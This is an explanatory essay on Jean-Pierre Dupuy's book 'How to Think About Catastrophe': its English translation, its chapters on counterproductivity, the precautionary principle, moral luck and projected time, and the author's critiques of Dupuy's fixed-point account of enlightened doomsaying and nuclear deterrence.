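# Jean-Pierre Dupuy's "How to Think About Catastrophe": the book, its argument and its reception in English

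## A French book of 2002 and its English edition of 2022

*How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022) is the English translation of *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), by the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. The book makes one continuous argument over a prologue and twelve chapters. Dupuy holds that people fail to act on disasters they know are coming because they cannot believe in them, and that they would act if they treated the disaster as part of a fixed future. He calls this approach "enlightened doomsaying", which means announcing a catastrophe as inescapable so that people act to prevent it.

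The Paris publisher Seuil published the original. M. B. DeBevoise and Mark R. Anspach translated it into English, and Michigan State University Press published the translation on 1 November 2022, though some library records and reviews give the year as 2023. The English edition is short, at xiii + 165 pages.

Matthew Childs's review of the translation, *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, describes Dupuy as writing in the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001. That is true of the finished book, and the attacks may have affected its tone, but they cannot be the source of its theory. According to a note in the record of the French paperback, *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2004), Dupuy presented a first version on 1 March 2001, at the opening session of a seminar on risk that the state planning commission held with the environment ministry and the finance ministry's forecasting office.

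### Dupuy, Illich and Jonas

Dupuy, born in 1941, trained as an engineer at the École Polytechnique and the École des Mines. He later taught philosophy at the Polytechnique and, for one quarter of each year, at Stanford. On his Stanford profile, he calls the 2002 book the first in a sequence of works on catastrophe. He has also advised the French state on the kind of danger he writes about. The abstract of *Time and catastrophe* (2023), an interview with him, lists him as the first chair of the nuclear safety authority's ethics committee.

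Dupuy starts from two older thinkers. Ivan Illich (1926–2002), a former priest who became a critic of industrial society, gave him the idea of counterproductivity, which is that an institution or technology begins to defeat its own purpose when it grows past a certain size. Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German philosopher, gave him what Dupuy, in *Penser les événements extrêmes* (2010), calls an ethics of the future, meaning any ethics that treats keeping the future habitable for humanity as an absolute duty.

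### Prevention and the precautionary principle

Much of the book depends on a pair of terms from public policy that are easy to run together.

For Dupuy, prevention means acting so that a possible bad event remains an unrealized possibility. In *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé* (2003), he gives the everyday example of Bison futé, the French service that forecasts road traffic. He explains in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* that the service announces the traffic there would be if drivers kept to their planned day, hour and route. If enough of them change their plans, the jam never forms. Nobody then accuses the forecasters of being wrong, because it remains true that there could have been a jam.

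The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of scientific certainty must not delay measures against grave and irreversible damage. The version Dupuy works from also requires the measures to be proportionate and their cost to be economically acceptable. In the 2003 article he credits this wording to the Barnier law, a French statute on the environment. In English texts of 2005 and 2009 he mistakenly credits it to the Maastricht treaty, which mentions the principle but doesn't define it.

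An official French report of 2000, by Philippe Kourilsky and Geneviève Viney, assigned prevention to risks that experts have established and precaution to risks they can only guess at. Under this division, prevention applies to an explosives depot beside a town, and precaution applies to a new chemical that a few toxicologists suspect is harmful. Dupuy thinks the division doesn't hold up, and he spends a good part of the book arguing that precaution is the wrong answer to catastrophe.

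### The prologue and the twelve chapters

The prologue, "A Time of Catastrophes", introduces the puzzle that underlies the rest of the book. A disaster seems impossible until it happens, and then it seems to have been possible all along. Childs quotes the key sentence, in which a catastrophe "becomes possible in the course of 'possibilizing' itself". In the 2003 article, Dupuy introduces nearly the same sentence with the philosopher Henri Bergson's memory of August 1914. Before Germany declared war, Bergson had thought war both probable and impossible. When it came, he was struck by how easily it had become real.

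Part One, "Risk and Fatality", has five chapters, more than either of the other two parts. In chapter 1, "A Singular Point of View", Dupuy sets out the position from which he will argue. Chapter 2 is titled "Sacrifice, Counterproductivity, and Ethics, or the Logic of the Detour". A detour here is a step away from a goal taken in order to reach it later, such as accepting a loss now for a larger gain in the future. Dupuy considers the capacity for detours the mark of intelligence, but thinks industrial society has made itself stupid by overusing it. He also objects to treating suffering as a production cost of general well-being, and compares this to the reasoning of Caiaphas, the high priest in John's Gospel, who held that it was expedient for one man to die for the people.

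In chapter 3, "Fate, Risk, and Responsibility", Dupuy considers whether to describe a disaster that people bring on themselves as destiny, as a calculable hazard, or as something they must answer for. Childs found chapter 4, "The Autonomy of Technology", the most striking. Dupuy begins it with work he did with Henri Atlan and Moshe Koppel on how a whole relates to the individuals who make it up, and uses that work to explain why technology can seem to its makers to run by itself. In chapter 5, "Doomsaying on Trial", he turns to the case against doomsayers.

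The three chapters of Part Two, "The Limits of Economic Rationality", cover how economists and risk managers handle an unknown future. The title of chapter 6 places precaution "Between Risk and Uncertainty". Economists have long used "risk" for cases where observed frequencies yield a probability and "uncertainty" for cases where they do not. Chapter 7, "The Veil of Ignorance and Moral Luck", takes its first term from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Moral luck is the idea that others may rightly judge an act by results the agent could not foresee or control. In chapter 8, "Knowing Is Not Believing", Dupuy argues for the claim in the title.

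Part Three, "The Limits of Moral Philosophy and the Necessity of Metaphysics", sets out Dupuy's own proposal in four chapters. In "Memory of the Future" (chapter 9), he invites readers to imagine looking back from after the catastrophe. In chapter 10, "Predicting the Future in Order to Change It (Jonah vs. Jonas)", he pairs the philosopher Hans Jonas with the biblical prophet Jonah, whose prophecy that Nineveh would be destroyed led its people to repent, so the city survived. Chapter 11 contrasts "projected time", a loop in which the future is fixed, with "occurring time", the ordinary picture of a future that branches. In the last chapter, "The Rationality of Doomsaying", Dupuy discusses nuclear war and whether a reasonable person can think in this way.

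### What English readers had before 2022

The English translation appeared twenty years after the French book, but Dupuy had already presented its doctrine in English. He gave a paper on it at a Stanford conference on rational choice theory and the humanities, held on 29–30 April 2005, and the online journal *Anthropoetics* published it. The paper covers the ground of chapters 6 to 12 in much the same order, which makes it the nearest thing to an English abridgement before the translation.

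Other versions from the same year had narrower purposes. *Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005) applied the approach to nanotechnology for readers of *Techné*, a philosophy of technology journal. *Vivre avec l'incertitude* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005), published in English with a French abstract in a geoscience journal of the French Academy of Sciences, used abrupt climate change as its example. *The Critique of the Precautionary Principle* (Dupuy, 2009), a chapter in the reference work *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, condensed the argument.

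A journal of Ritsumeikan University in Japan later published *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, a brief introduction for non-specialists in which Dupuy retells the story of Noah. A Japanese collection about his thought, Tonaki and Morimoto's *Catastrophy kara no Tetsugaku*, appeared in 2015. In its notice of the collection, the University of Tokyo attributes Japanese interest in Dupuy to the country's recent disasters, above all the earthquake and nuclear accident of 2011.

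Whole books by Dupuy also appeared in English, and DeBevoise had already translated at least two of them. *The Mark of the Sacred* (2013) is about religion and reason. Its publisher introduced Dupuy as the prophet of "enlightened doomsaying", though the main statement of that doctrine was still available only in French. *Economy and the Future* followed in 2014. *A Short Treatise on the Metaphysics of Tsunamis* (2015) is about how people have interpreted great disasters, from the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 to the Indian Ocean tsunami.

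In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy names three books, published in French in 2002, 2012 and 2019, as the stages of his thinking. The second, *Economy and the Future*, appeared in English eight years before the first.

### A new title and some inherited terms

The French title, *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé: Quand l'impossible est certain*, literally means "For an enlightened catastrophism: when the impossible is certain". The English edition has a main title that sounds like a handbook's, *How to Think About Catastrophe*, and names the doctrine only in the subtitle, *Toward a Theory of Enlightened Doomsaying*. It drops the phrase about the impossible. Dupuy may not regret the omission, since by 2020 he was complaining that readers confused the certain with the necessary.

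The English edition translates *catastrophisme* as "doomsaying" rather than the literal "catastrophism", which appears in the University of Tokyo notice as "enlightened catastrophism". The French word means the habit of expecting the worst, whereas doomsaying is done aloud, in front of others, which suits an argument whose models are prophets. In 2010 Dupuy wrote that he had picked the French name out of a taste for provocation, and the English keeps that, since hardly anyone wants to be known as a doomsayer either. The translators did not have to invent "enlightened doomsaying", because Dupuy was using it in English by 2005.

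The Stanford paper already has English terms for Dupuy's two kinds of time, too. It uses "occurring time" for *temps de l'histoire*, "time of history", and "projected time" for *temps du projet*, "time of the project". Neither is a close match. *Histoire* is an everyday word, while "occurring time" sounds unnatural in English. A *projet* is a plan that someone means to carry out, but "projected" may first make an English reader think of a forecast, as in projected sales. Dupuy's idea includes both senses, but the French term emphasises the plan, and his favourite example of projected time is France's old system of national economic planning.

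A smaller change is in the heading of Part Three, which in French is *L'embarras de la philosophie morale, l'indispensable métaphysique*, roughly "The predicament of moral philosophy, the indispensability of metaphysics". The English edition replaces *embarras* with "limits", to match the limits of economic rationality in Part Two, which makes the book look more symmetrical.

### A Girardian series and a climate blurb

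The translation belongs to the series Studies in Violence, Mimesis, and Culture. In *The Staying Power of Girard* (2024), Michigan State University Press describes it as one of its two series on the thought of René Girard, the French theorist who held that people learn what to desire by imitating one another. Dupuy has close ties to Girard. He co-edited a book on him in 1982, and the Brazilian biographical page *Jean-Pierre Dupuy* lists him as research director of Imitatio, a San Francisco foundation for the study of Girard's theory. The editor, William Johnsen, also linked the book to Girard in *From the Editor* (2022), where he wrote that he had just reread the proofs and then turned directly to a passage from Girard about terrorism and pandemics. Yet the book seems not to mention Girard. The series reflects Dupuy's intellectual ties better than it reflects the book's argument, in which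 Illich and Jonas matter far more.

The publisher's other recommendation comes from Jerry Brown, twice governor of California. Brown praises the book as a meditation on "today's nuclear and climate horror" and sums up the remedy as "utter clarity about the doom that awaits us, thereby forestalling its realization". That is a pretty good one-line summary of enlightened doomsaying. The pairing of nuclear and climate, which also runs through the publisher's description, is more misleading.

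That description looks like a reworking of the text on the back of the French edition. Both begin with the idea that humanity has become able to destroy itself, directly with weapons or indirectly by altering the conditions it needs to survive. The English version adds "the looming cloud of climate change" to the indirect route and later includes a question about a "sustainable future"; neither phrase is in the French. The English ends with a call to "radically alter our ethics", while the French ends with a harder demand, that people face the catastrophe as inescapable and not merely possible.

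Dupuy mentions climate change only in passing in the book and writes very little about climate policy. The publisher's connection does have some basis, since in the 2003 article he already ranked global warming as the gravest of three reasons why the industrial way of life cannot last.

The English edition also has no new text by Dupuy to bring the argument up to date. Its contents list runs from the prologue to the index, with no added preface or afterword. Childs quotes the prologue from page xii, and there are only thirteen roman-numbered pages, so there was hardly room for a new preface. Seven years earlier, the same press had added a postscript on the 2011 nuclear accident in Japan to the American edition of the tsunami essay.

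## Why knowing about a danger is not enough: Parts One and Two

In the first eight chapters, Dupuy tries to explain why people who know about a danger carry on as before. He starts from Illich's idea of counterproductivity, with the car as his main example.

### The car and the bicycle

A car saves its owner time on the road, but the owner has to spend time at work to pay for it. In 1974 Dupuy set out to measure whether this exchange is worthwhile. The transport economist Héran (2014), in *Automobile versus bicyclette*, traces the calculation to a research centre on well-being that Dupuy had co-founded two years earlier. Dupuy and a colleague, Y. Debouverie, divided the yearly cost of a car by hourly income to get the hours of work it required. They added the hours of driving and the hours lost to things like repairs, traffic jams and hospital stays. Then they divided the distance covered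 in the year by the total hours to get the car's effective speed.

Their figures, for 1967, appeared in an appendix to the French edition of Illich's *Energy and Equity*. In effective speed, no car was faster than a bicycle for any of the four occupations listed. A senior executive in Paris travelled at an effective 14 km/h in a Citroën 2CV, the same as on a bicycle. A farm worker, who earned much less, travelled at 8 km/h in the 2CV and 4 km/h in the large Citroën DS21, compared with 12 km/h on a bicycle.

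Dupuy repeats the finding in the book, writing that the average French person of the late 1960s spent more than four hours a day on the car, mostly working to pay for it, and that the situation has probably got worse since. Elsewhere he puts the average effective speed at about 7 km/h, a little faster than walking. This is a detour in the sense of chapter 2, because people work longer to travel faster without ending up any faster.

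Dupuy himself saw two weaknesses in the calculation, and Héran quotes him on both in *About the effective speed of transport modes*. People can't usually swap an hour of work for an hour of travel, at least in the short run. Work also gives people a place in society, so an hour of it is not simply time lost.

Héran's own objection does more damage. He writes effective speed as

E = 1 / (1/s + k/w)

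where s is the average speed from door to door, k the cost per kilometre for each passenger, and w the hourly wage. For France in 2012 he takes 40 km/h, €0.25 and €13. Each kilometre then takes a minute and a half of driving and a little over a minute of work, which makes an effective speed of 22.6 km/h. The bicycle's is 13. Since 1967 real hourly wages had risen by about 150 per cent and the real cost of a kilometre by only about 30 per cent, so Dupuy's remark that things had got worse looks wrong. In the 2014 study Héran suspects that the car was slightly ahead even in the early 1970s, because Dupuy and Debouverie took their costs from a motoring magazine that assumed new cars. He finds that the bicycle still wins in cities.

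The formula is also a problem for the idea of counterproductivity, because E keeps rising with s, towards a ceiling of w/k (52 km/h in the French case). To find a speed beyond which going faster is a loss, Héran has to include harms that grow with speed, such as accidents, noise and urban sprawl. This is a reasonable way to defend the idea, but it depends on the harm drivers do to everyone, not on their own wasted time.

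### Why technology seems to run by itself

Héran thinks Illich was right about something else, the car's "radical monopoly". Past a certain speed, cars displace other ways of getting around, until people who would rather walk or cycle need a car too. This can happen without anyone deciding on it. In chapter 4, Dupuy tries to explain how people can together produce something that none of them can control.

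The explanation comes from Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American scientist who wanted to account for counterproductivity. His conjecture, which Childs quotes and which Dupuy had worked on with Atlan and Koppel, is that the more rigid the relations between individuals are, the more the whole will seem to its members to have "a dynamic of its own" that they cannot master. Von Foerster isn't claiming that the whole has a will. If the others' behaviour more or less dictates what each person does, what they produce together looks to each of them like an outside force.

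Imitation locks a technology in because people adopt it when others have, and each new user gives the next a better reason to follow. This helps to explain why Dupuy calls technology "self-fulfilling". *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, his 2005 Stanford paper, describes a similar process as positive feedback, in which a small fluctuation early in the life of a technical system can grow until it sets the direction of the whole. From inside the system, that direction looks like fate, though it could easily have been different.

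In another 2010 article, *Penser les évènements extrêmes*, written for the *Annales des Mines*, Dupuy borrows a model of such feedback from the sociologist Vilfredo Pareto. Ten thousand tokens fall into a hundred cups. If they fall independently, most cups end up with about a hundred. If a cup attracts more tokens the more it already holds, a few cups end up with far more than the rest. Dupuy uses the model to explain extreme events rather than technology, but it fits technology well, because which cup ends up fullest depends a lot on where the first tokens happen to land.

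A few pages later, Dupuy turns from the users of technology to its makers. He writes of the "quasi-theological exhilaration of fabricating an automaton", meaning a creature that sets the rules of its own behaviour, and of the makers' desire to lose themselves in the mirror it holds up to them. This is hard to reconcile with von Foerster's conjecture, which holds that technology looks autonomous to people who are caught up in it. In the automaton passage, some people want technology to be autonomous and enjoy making it so. Both explanations may be true, but the first would call for looser ties between people, and the second for some restraint on engineers' ambitions.

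### Precaution and the wrong kind of uncertainty

In Part Two Dupuy turns to existing methods for dealing with an uncertain future, above all the precautionary principle. In *The Precautionary Principle and Enlightened Doomsaying* (2013), he grants that the principle responds to a real problem but thinks it can't solve that problem. One of his objections in the 2005 paper is that the principle requires measures in proportion to the damage, and nobody can say what is proportionate when the damage is unknown. He then makes three larger objections, which correspond to chapters 6, 7 and 8 of the book.

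Dupuy first argues that precaution rests on a mistaken idea of uncertainty. In the 2005 paper, he equates the official French distinction between prevention and precaution with the economists' distinction between risk and uncertainty, which John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight drew independently in 1921. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage eliminated the economists' distinction by treating a probability as an expression of how a consistent person would choose. Such a probability need not match any regularity in nature, so people can assign one to anything.

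Suppose toxicologists think there is one chance in ten that a new chemical is harmful, and that if it is, it will kill one user in a thousand. Multiplying the two gives each user a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death, which an insurer can treat like any measured risk. This removes the difference between precaution and prevention, and Dupuy thinks what people call precaution is usually just cost-benefit analysis with a more impressive name.

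Savage's approach treats all uncertainty as missing knowledge. Dupuy replies with three arguments that no amount of research would remove the uncertainty about great catastrophes.

One argument concerns ecosystems, which can absorb a great deal of damage and then, past a threshold, collapse or turn into something else. This passage is also in the book, on page 85. Cost-benefit analysis is useless far from the threshold, because the damage seems to have no consequences, and meaningless close to it, because no benefit could justify crossing. Another argument concerns technical systems, whose positive feedback makes their course impossible to foresee. The last is a logical argument that nobody can predict an event that depends on future knowledge, because predicting that knowledge would mean already having it. Dupuy's example is a financial bubble. If traders foresaw the date of the crash, they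 would sell at once and the crash would come earlier.

The logical argument is the strongest, although it shows only that we can't know the date of the crash. We could still know that one is coming. The argument from thresholds is weaker, because not knowing where a threshold lies looks like an ordinary gap in knowledge that ecologists can try to fill.

Dupuy also overstates how completely economists accepted Savage's theory. Treich's *Economic approaches to precaution* presents two economic theories of the precautionary principle. One keeps the standard framework, in which people revise their probabilities as evidence comes in. The other starts from ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets with unknown odds, which Savage's theory does not allow for.

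Claude Henry and Marc Henry had formalised precaution by 2002, the year of Dupuy's book. In *Formalization and Applications of the Precautionary Principle*, Henry and Henry (2026) describe a planner who follows Savage and disregards any option on which the science is ambiguous. They prove that this planner does worse than necessary for a wide class of public preferences. In a published *Discussion* of the paper, Tallon (2026) places it in a broader decision-theory literature that departs from Savage's approach.

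The French economist Godard (2026), in *On the Precautionary Principle*, recalls another model, by Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in which scientific uncertainty itself has a precautionary effect because planners can expect better information later. This is a fair answer to the complaint that economists can't tell precaution from prevention, but not to Dupuy's deeper complaint. The model assumes that knowledge will improve, and Dupuy denies that planners can count on this. He points out that research sometimes uncovers hidden complications and leaves the decision-maker less certain than before.

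Dupuy then applies the principle to itself. Officials who invoke it must know that there is something they don't know. Only some systems of epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, have an axiom that guarantees this. Dupuy's counterexample is the eye's blind spot, where people do not see and do not see that they do not see. If people can be unaware of their own ignorance in the same way, nobody can be sure whether the conditions for precaution hold. He concludes that the principle "will invalidate itself before our eyes". Dupuy makes this charge in the book as well. In its introduction to *Tenir l'impossible pour certain*, Delannoy's review of the French original, the journal *Futuribles* noted that Dupuy found precaution "self-contradictory".

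Godard, who has defended the principle for more than twenty years, takes the opposite view. In *Charte de l'environnement*, an article on the plan to write precaution into the French constitution, he argues that a proportionate version of the principle passes the test of being applied to itself and still leads to balanced decisions over the longer term. Dupuy's test seems to be whether anyone can tell when the principle applies, and Godard's whether it is prudent to have such a principle at all. Dupuy's conclusion is too strong in any case. The precautionary principle can't cover dangers that nobody suspects, but neither can any other rule, including enlightened doomsaying, because nobody can announce a catastrophe they haven't thought of.

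Dupuy and Godard do agree that unrefuted hypotheses don't all deserve the same consideration. In the *Annales des Mines* article, Dupuy jokes that no one has established that God isn't a bloodthirsty tiger, so it would be prudent not to dismiss the hypothesis. Godard (2006), in *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme*, treats the habit of giving all such hypotheses equal consideration as an involuntary form of catastrophism.

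### Moral luck

The second charge concerns how people judge a decision once they know how it turned out. In the 2005 paper, Dupuy begins with an urn in which two out of three balls are black. Anyone betting on the colour of the next ball should bet on black. If a white ball comes out, black was still the right bet, and the person should make it again next time.

Dupuy then imagines a man who drives home drunk from a party, brakes too late at a red light and skids across a pedestrian crossing. If the crossing is empty, he only gets a fright. If he kills a child there, the law and other people will judge him much more harshly, although he did exactly the same thing. Dupuy thinks the outcome also affects how people judge a sober driver who did nothing wrong, and how that driver judges himself.

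His third case comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. A painter, whom Dupuy calls "Gauguin" for convenience, leaves his wife and children for Tahiti in the hope of painting masterpieces. Williams argued that only success could justify the painter, and that success is partly a matter of luck. When he leaves, nobody, including the painter himself, can say whether he is doing right.

Dupuy compares humanity's position to Gauguin's. Humanity has chosen to develop its powers in a way that may end in catastrophe, and only the outcome will show whether the choice was right. People today can't know the answer, but they know it will depend on things still hidden from them. An ethics that only weighs probabilities leaves this out, and Dupuy thinks the precautionary principle is an ethics of this kind.

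The urn shows a real difference between betting and blaming, but its implications for policy are less clear. Some philosophers reject moral luck and hold that the lucky drunk driver is as guilty as the unlucky one. Even if Dupuy is right about the verdict, a planner has to choose with the information available now. The prospect of blame is a reason to avoid the worst outcome, but a cost-benefit analyst who assigned that outcome a high enough cost would give the same advice. Godard's point that precautionary measures are provisional partly answers the charge, since officials can change them as they learn more. But they can change a measure without finding that the earlier decision was wrong.

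The comparison also has a problem, because Gauguin lives to find out whether he was right, whereas a catastrophe that ended humanity would leave no one to judge. Dupuy has something like an answer in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. He argues that if people closed off the future, they would also destroy the meaning of all history, so their responsibility is to themselves, here and now, and not to descendants who may never exist.

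### Knowing is not believing

Dupuy considers his third charge the most important. He argues that supporters of precaution worry about gaps in the science, but the real obstacle is that people cannot believe the worst will happen, even when they know it will.

In the 2005 paper he points out that before anyone talked of precaution, governments did not practise prevention either, but waited for the catastrophe and acted afterwards. He also cites an English researcher's "inverse principle of risk evaluation", according to which a community recognises a danger only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. Averting the gravest dangers would mean questioning what people regard as progress, so they don't believe in the dangers.

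*Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* uses the climate as its example. Scientists had made global warming known more than 25 years earlier, and hardly anyone responded. Forecasts of warming by the end of this century ranged from two to six degrees Celsius, but Dupuy attributes half of that uncertainty to not knowing what people would do about emissions. He finds it absurd to suppose that people fail to act because they don't know how they will act. He also cites Primo Levi, who wanted to understand why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the railway platform at Auschwitz-Birkenau. Levi quoted an old German adage that things whose existence is not morally possible cannot exist.

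These examples make disbelief plausible, but they don't show that it is the main obstacle. Dupuy himself mentions other obstacles in the 2005 paper. He says that experts avoid addressing the public for fear of causing panic, and that politicians mostly lack scientific training and don't look beyond the next few years or their own borders. If he is right, much of the public never properly heard the warning, and politicians have reasons not to act even on what they fully believe. A government can also believe in climate change and still wait for other countries to cut their emissions first.

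The charge is also unfair to the principle, whose wording forbids officials to use scientific doubt as an excuse for inaction and doesn't claim that doubt is the cause. Dupuy himself calls uncertainty "at most an alibi". For Godard, the main idea is to take grave and irreversible threats into account early. French supporters of the principle started from the same failure as Dupuy, pointing to asbestos, contaminated blood and mad cow disease, where the authorities had waited too long. But Dupuy is right that a duty to act early does little for an official who doesn't believe in the danger. He traces this disbelief partly to psychology and partly to the ordinary view that the future is not yet real, which he sets out to replace in Part Three.

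By 2010 Dupuy was putting the charge differently. In the *Annales des Mines* article, he writes that the principle's "original sin" was to start from what people know about a risk instead of from the size of the stakes. He argues that people can now produce and destroy on a scale they can't imagine, and that this inability is new, while the lack of knowledge is not.

Dupuy also came to think that the language of risk was too narrow. In *Les rêves de la raison*, a preface to a collection on precaution, Dupuy (2004) says that a risk requires a possible harm, some degree of likelihood, and a population whose losses measure the harm. When promoters of nanotechnology predict that it will change civilisation, nobody can say whether the change would be good or bad, how likely it is, or how to add up its effects on everyone. Mark Hunyadi, who organised the collection, and his co-authors kept the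 word "precaution" and tried to give it a better meaning. Dupuy thought this was a lost cause and instead chose "catastrophism", the word that moderate supporters of precaution used to dismiss Jonas's followers as irrational.

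## Treating the catastrophe as certain: Part Three and its later restatement

Dupuy's remedy for disbelief is to change how people picture the future. He starts from Bergson's memory of the outbreak of the First World War.

### Bergson on the possible

Bergson explains how war could have seemed both probable and impossible by drawing on his view of art, in which an artist who makes a new work creates its possibility at the same moment. Simmons (2016), in *Reasoning the Disaster*, quotes the essay in which Bergson argues that a new reality casts its image back into the past, so that people then find it had been possible all along. Bergson calls the possible "the mirage of the present in the past". Dupuy extends this, with some hesitation, to destruction, arguing that the terrorists of 11 September 2001 created the possibility of their attack by carrying it out.

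The step from art to war is doubtful. Nobody could have described a symphony in detail before its composer wrote it, but generals had planned for a war between France and Germany for decades, and Bergson thought it probable, though he couldn't take it seriously. So Dupuy has a good point about psychology, that people often can't believe in a disaster until it happens. But he hasn't shown that the war was impossible beforehand, and he mentions the common-sense reply that whatever happened must have been possible.

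The psychological point alone creates a practical puzzle. People have to believe in a catastrophe before they will prevent it, but if they do prevent it, it goes on seeming impossible and their efforts look needless. If a town raises its flood defences in time, its residents see the expensive wall but not the damage it prevented. People don't reliably learn from disasters that do happen either, because they soon get used to them. Dupuy recalls that less than a month after the World Trade Center fell, the American authorities had to remind citizens how grave the event was.

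### Jonah and Jonas

Prophets face the same puzzle. Jonah at first runs away to sea rather than prophesy against Nineveh, and he is angry when the city repents and survives. In the reading that Simmons takes from Dupuy, Jonah ran away because he foresaw that his prophecy would make itself false. Simmons also mentions a simpler motive, which is that Jonah didn't want Nineveh saved because it was the capital of the Assyrians, Israel's fiercest enemies.

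The prophet Jonah and the philosopher Hans Jonas have the same name in French, a pun that is lost in the English chapter title, "Jonah vs. Jonas". The prophet was angry that the destruction he foretold didn't happen, but the philosopher argues that people prophesy doom in order to avert it. Jonas thinks it would be most unjust to mock the alarmists later because things turned out well, and writes that "To have been wrong may have been their merit." In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy adds that people may accuse doomsayers of causing the disaster if it comes, and laugh at them if it doesn't.

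Jonas gives alarmists a good excuse, but it won't make anyone believe them, because listeners who know that a prophet only means to frighten them can discount what he says. Dupuy therefore wants a prophecy that people can take as a true statement about the future.

Dupuy's model is Noah, as the German philosopher Günther Anders retold the story. Tired of giving warnings that nobody takes seriously, Noah puts on the sackcloth of a man who has lost a child or a wife. When a crowd asks who has died, he tells them that they have, and when they ask when it happened, he answers "Tomorrow". That evening a carpenter offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false". Noah has made his listeners look back on the flood from the day after it. The parable is a little odd as a model of prevention, though, because building an ark doesn't stop the flood and can only falsify the claim that nobody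 will be left alive.

### Occurring time and projected time

Dupuy blames people's disbelief partly on an inference they make from free will. If John is free not to pay back his debt tomorrow, it seems that "John will pay back his debt tomorrow" is neither true nor false today. People conclude that the future isn't real and holds nothing to fear. In the 2005 paper, Dupuy calls this inference a fallacy and sketches a picture of time that combines free will with a fixed future.

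| | Occurring time | Projected time |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | A tree that branches at each decision | A loop between past and future |
| The future | Open, with no branch real until people reach it | Fixed, though people cause it while reacting to their forecast of it |
| A disaster that never happens | It was possible, and it will always be true that it could have happened | It was impossible |
| A forecast of disaster | It describes what would happen if nobody acted | It has to describe what will happen |

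Prevention makes sense only in occurring time, where drivers who change their plans after hearing the traffic forecast avoid a jam that could have formed. In projected time, a jam that never forms was never possible, so there was nothing to prevent.

According to Shores (2022), in *Diabolical Diagramming*, Dupuy asks only that a metaphysics be consistent and useful for the problem at hand. He doesn't claim that projected time is the true picture. He compares choosing a metaphysics to choosing a geometry, which the mathematician Henri Poincaré thought people could do for convenience. But a convenient geometry makes calculations easier, whereas projected time is supposed to make people act, so readers have to judge it partly by whether it would do that.

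### Looking for a fixed point

A forecaster in projected time has to allow for the effect of the forecast. If f(x) is what happens after people hear forecast x, believe it and react, then a fixed point is a forecast for which f(x) = x.

French economic planning under Pierre Massé is Dupuy's best example. The planners consulted widely to find an image of the future that was attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to bring about. If, for example, the planners announced growth of 5 per cent, and firms believed them and invested enough to produce it, the forecast was a fixed point.

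A catastrophe is different when people can avert it but will act only if they expect it. If they believe a forecast of disaster, they act, and the disaster doesn't happen. If they believe a forecast of safety, they have no reason to act, and the disaster happens. So f(disaster) = safety and f(safety) = disaster, and neither forecast is a fixed point. Dupuy compares this to the old story of the killer judge, who kills people because it is written that they will commit a crime, and so prevents them from committing it.

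### The catastrophe as an accident

In the 2005 paper, Dupuy's solution is to include the catastrophe in the future as an accident. Doomsayers, he argues, should look for an image of the future that is repulsive and credible enough to make people block it, "barring an accident". The accident has a very small probability, ε, and deterrence (the effect of the feared future on what people do now) works with probability 1 − ε. Dupuy holds that deterrence works only because ε is not zero.

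If ε is 0.01, the future contains the catastrophe, so people who look ahead find something to fear. They act, and they escape with probability 0.99. If ε is 0.001, they escape with probability 0.999. The chance of escape rises towards 1 as ε shrinks, but it collapses when ε reaches zero. The future then contains no catastrophe to frighten people, so they stop acting and the disaster happens.

In occurring time, the accident and the escape would be two branches, and Dupuy admits that his claim would then be a tautology, since 0.99 is just 1 minus 0.01. He denies that they are branches, because an unrealised possibility has no place in projected time and so can't frighten anyone. The accident has to be an actual part of the future, "rather like a slip of the pen". He calls the fixed point a superposition, the quantum mechanics term for a combination of states, here the catastrophe and its absence.

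Dupuy finishes with a line from Jorge Luis Borges, "the future is inevitable, but it may not occur". Simmons quotes the same line with the future "inevitable and precise". The word "precise", missing from Dupuy's version, is awkward for him because he thinks the future is partly indeterminate.

Shores traces the small probability to chapter 12 of the 2002 book, so on this point the 2005 paper restates the book.

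The comparison with quantum mechanics doesn't help much. Physicists can distinguish a superposition from ordinary ignorance about which state a particle is in, because superposed states interfere with each other in ways that can show up in experiments. Dupuy mentions nothing similar for catastrophes, and says the paper isn't the place for the technical details of his solution.

A bigger problem is that ordinary probabilities can produce a fixed point too, even in branching time. Suppose forecasters can announce any probability of disaster, not just disaster or safety. If they announce zero, people relax and the real chance is 50 per cent. If they announce certainty, people do everything they can to prevent the disaster and the real chance is zero. If the real chance falls in a straight line as the announced probability rises, a forecast of one in three is a fixed point, because people react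 just enough to leave the chance at one in three.

I think introducing ε mostly restates the puzzle. For the fixed point to fall to 1 per cent, people would have to react to a forecast of 1 per cent as strongly as they react, in this example, to one of 98 per cent, which Dupuy thinks they don't do. He could reply that they should see the accident as part of the future and not as a one-in-a-hundred chance, but then they would have to forget about ε, which was supposed to make the theory consistent.

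### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear war, which Dupuy discusses in chapter 12, is the case that fits his theory best. In the introduction to his later book on the subject, *The War That Must Not Occur*, he says nuclear war gave him the template for projected time.

Under mutually assured destruction, each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The usual difficulty is that retaliating after an attack would save no one, so a rational leader would have no reason to order it, and an enemy who knew this would have no reason to fear it. In the annotated *Table of Contents for The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy says that the paradoxes of deterrence arise in occurring time and vanish in projected time. *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (Dupuy 2021) concludes that only "existential deterrence" can partly save the policy's rationality. On this theory, leaders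 don't need to make threats, because the weapons' existence is frightening enough. He also thinks that anyone who accepts his defence of deterrence must conclude that merely possessing nuclear weapons is a moral abomination.

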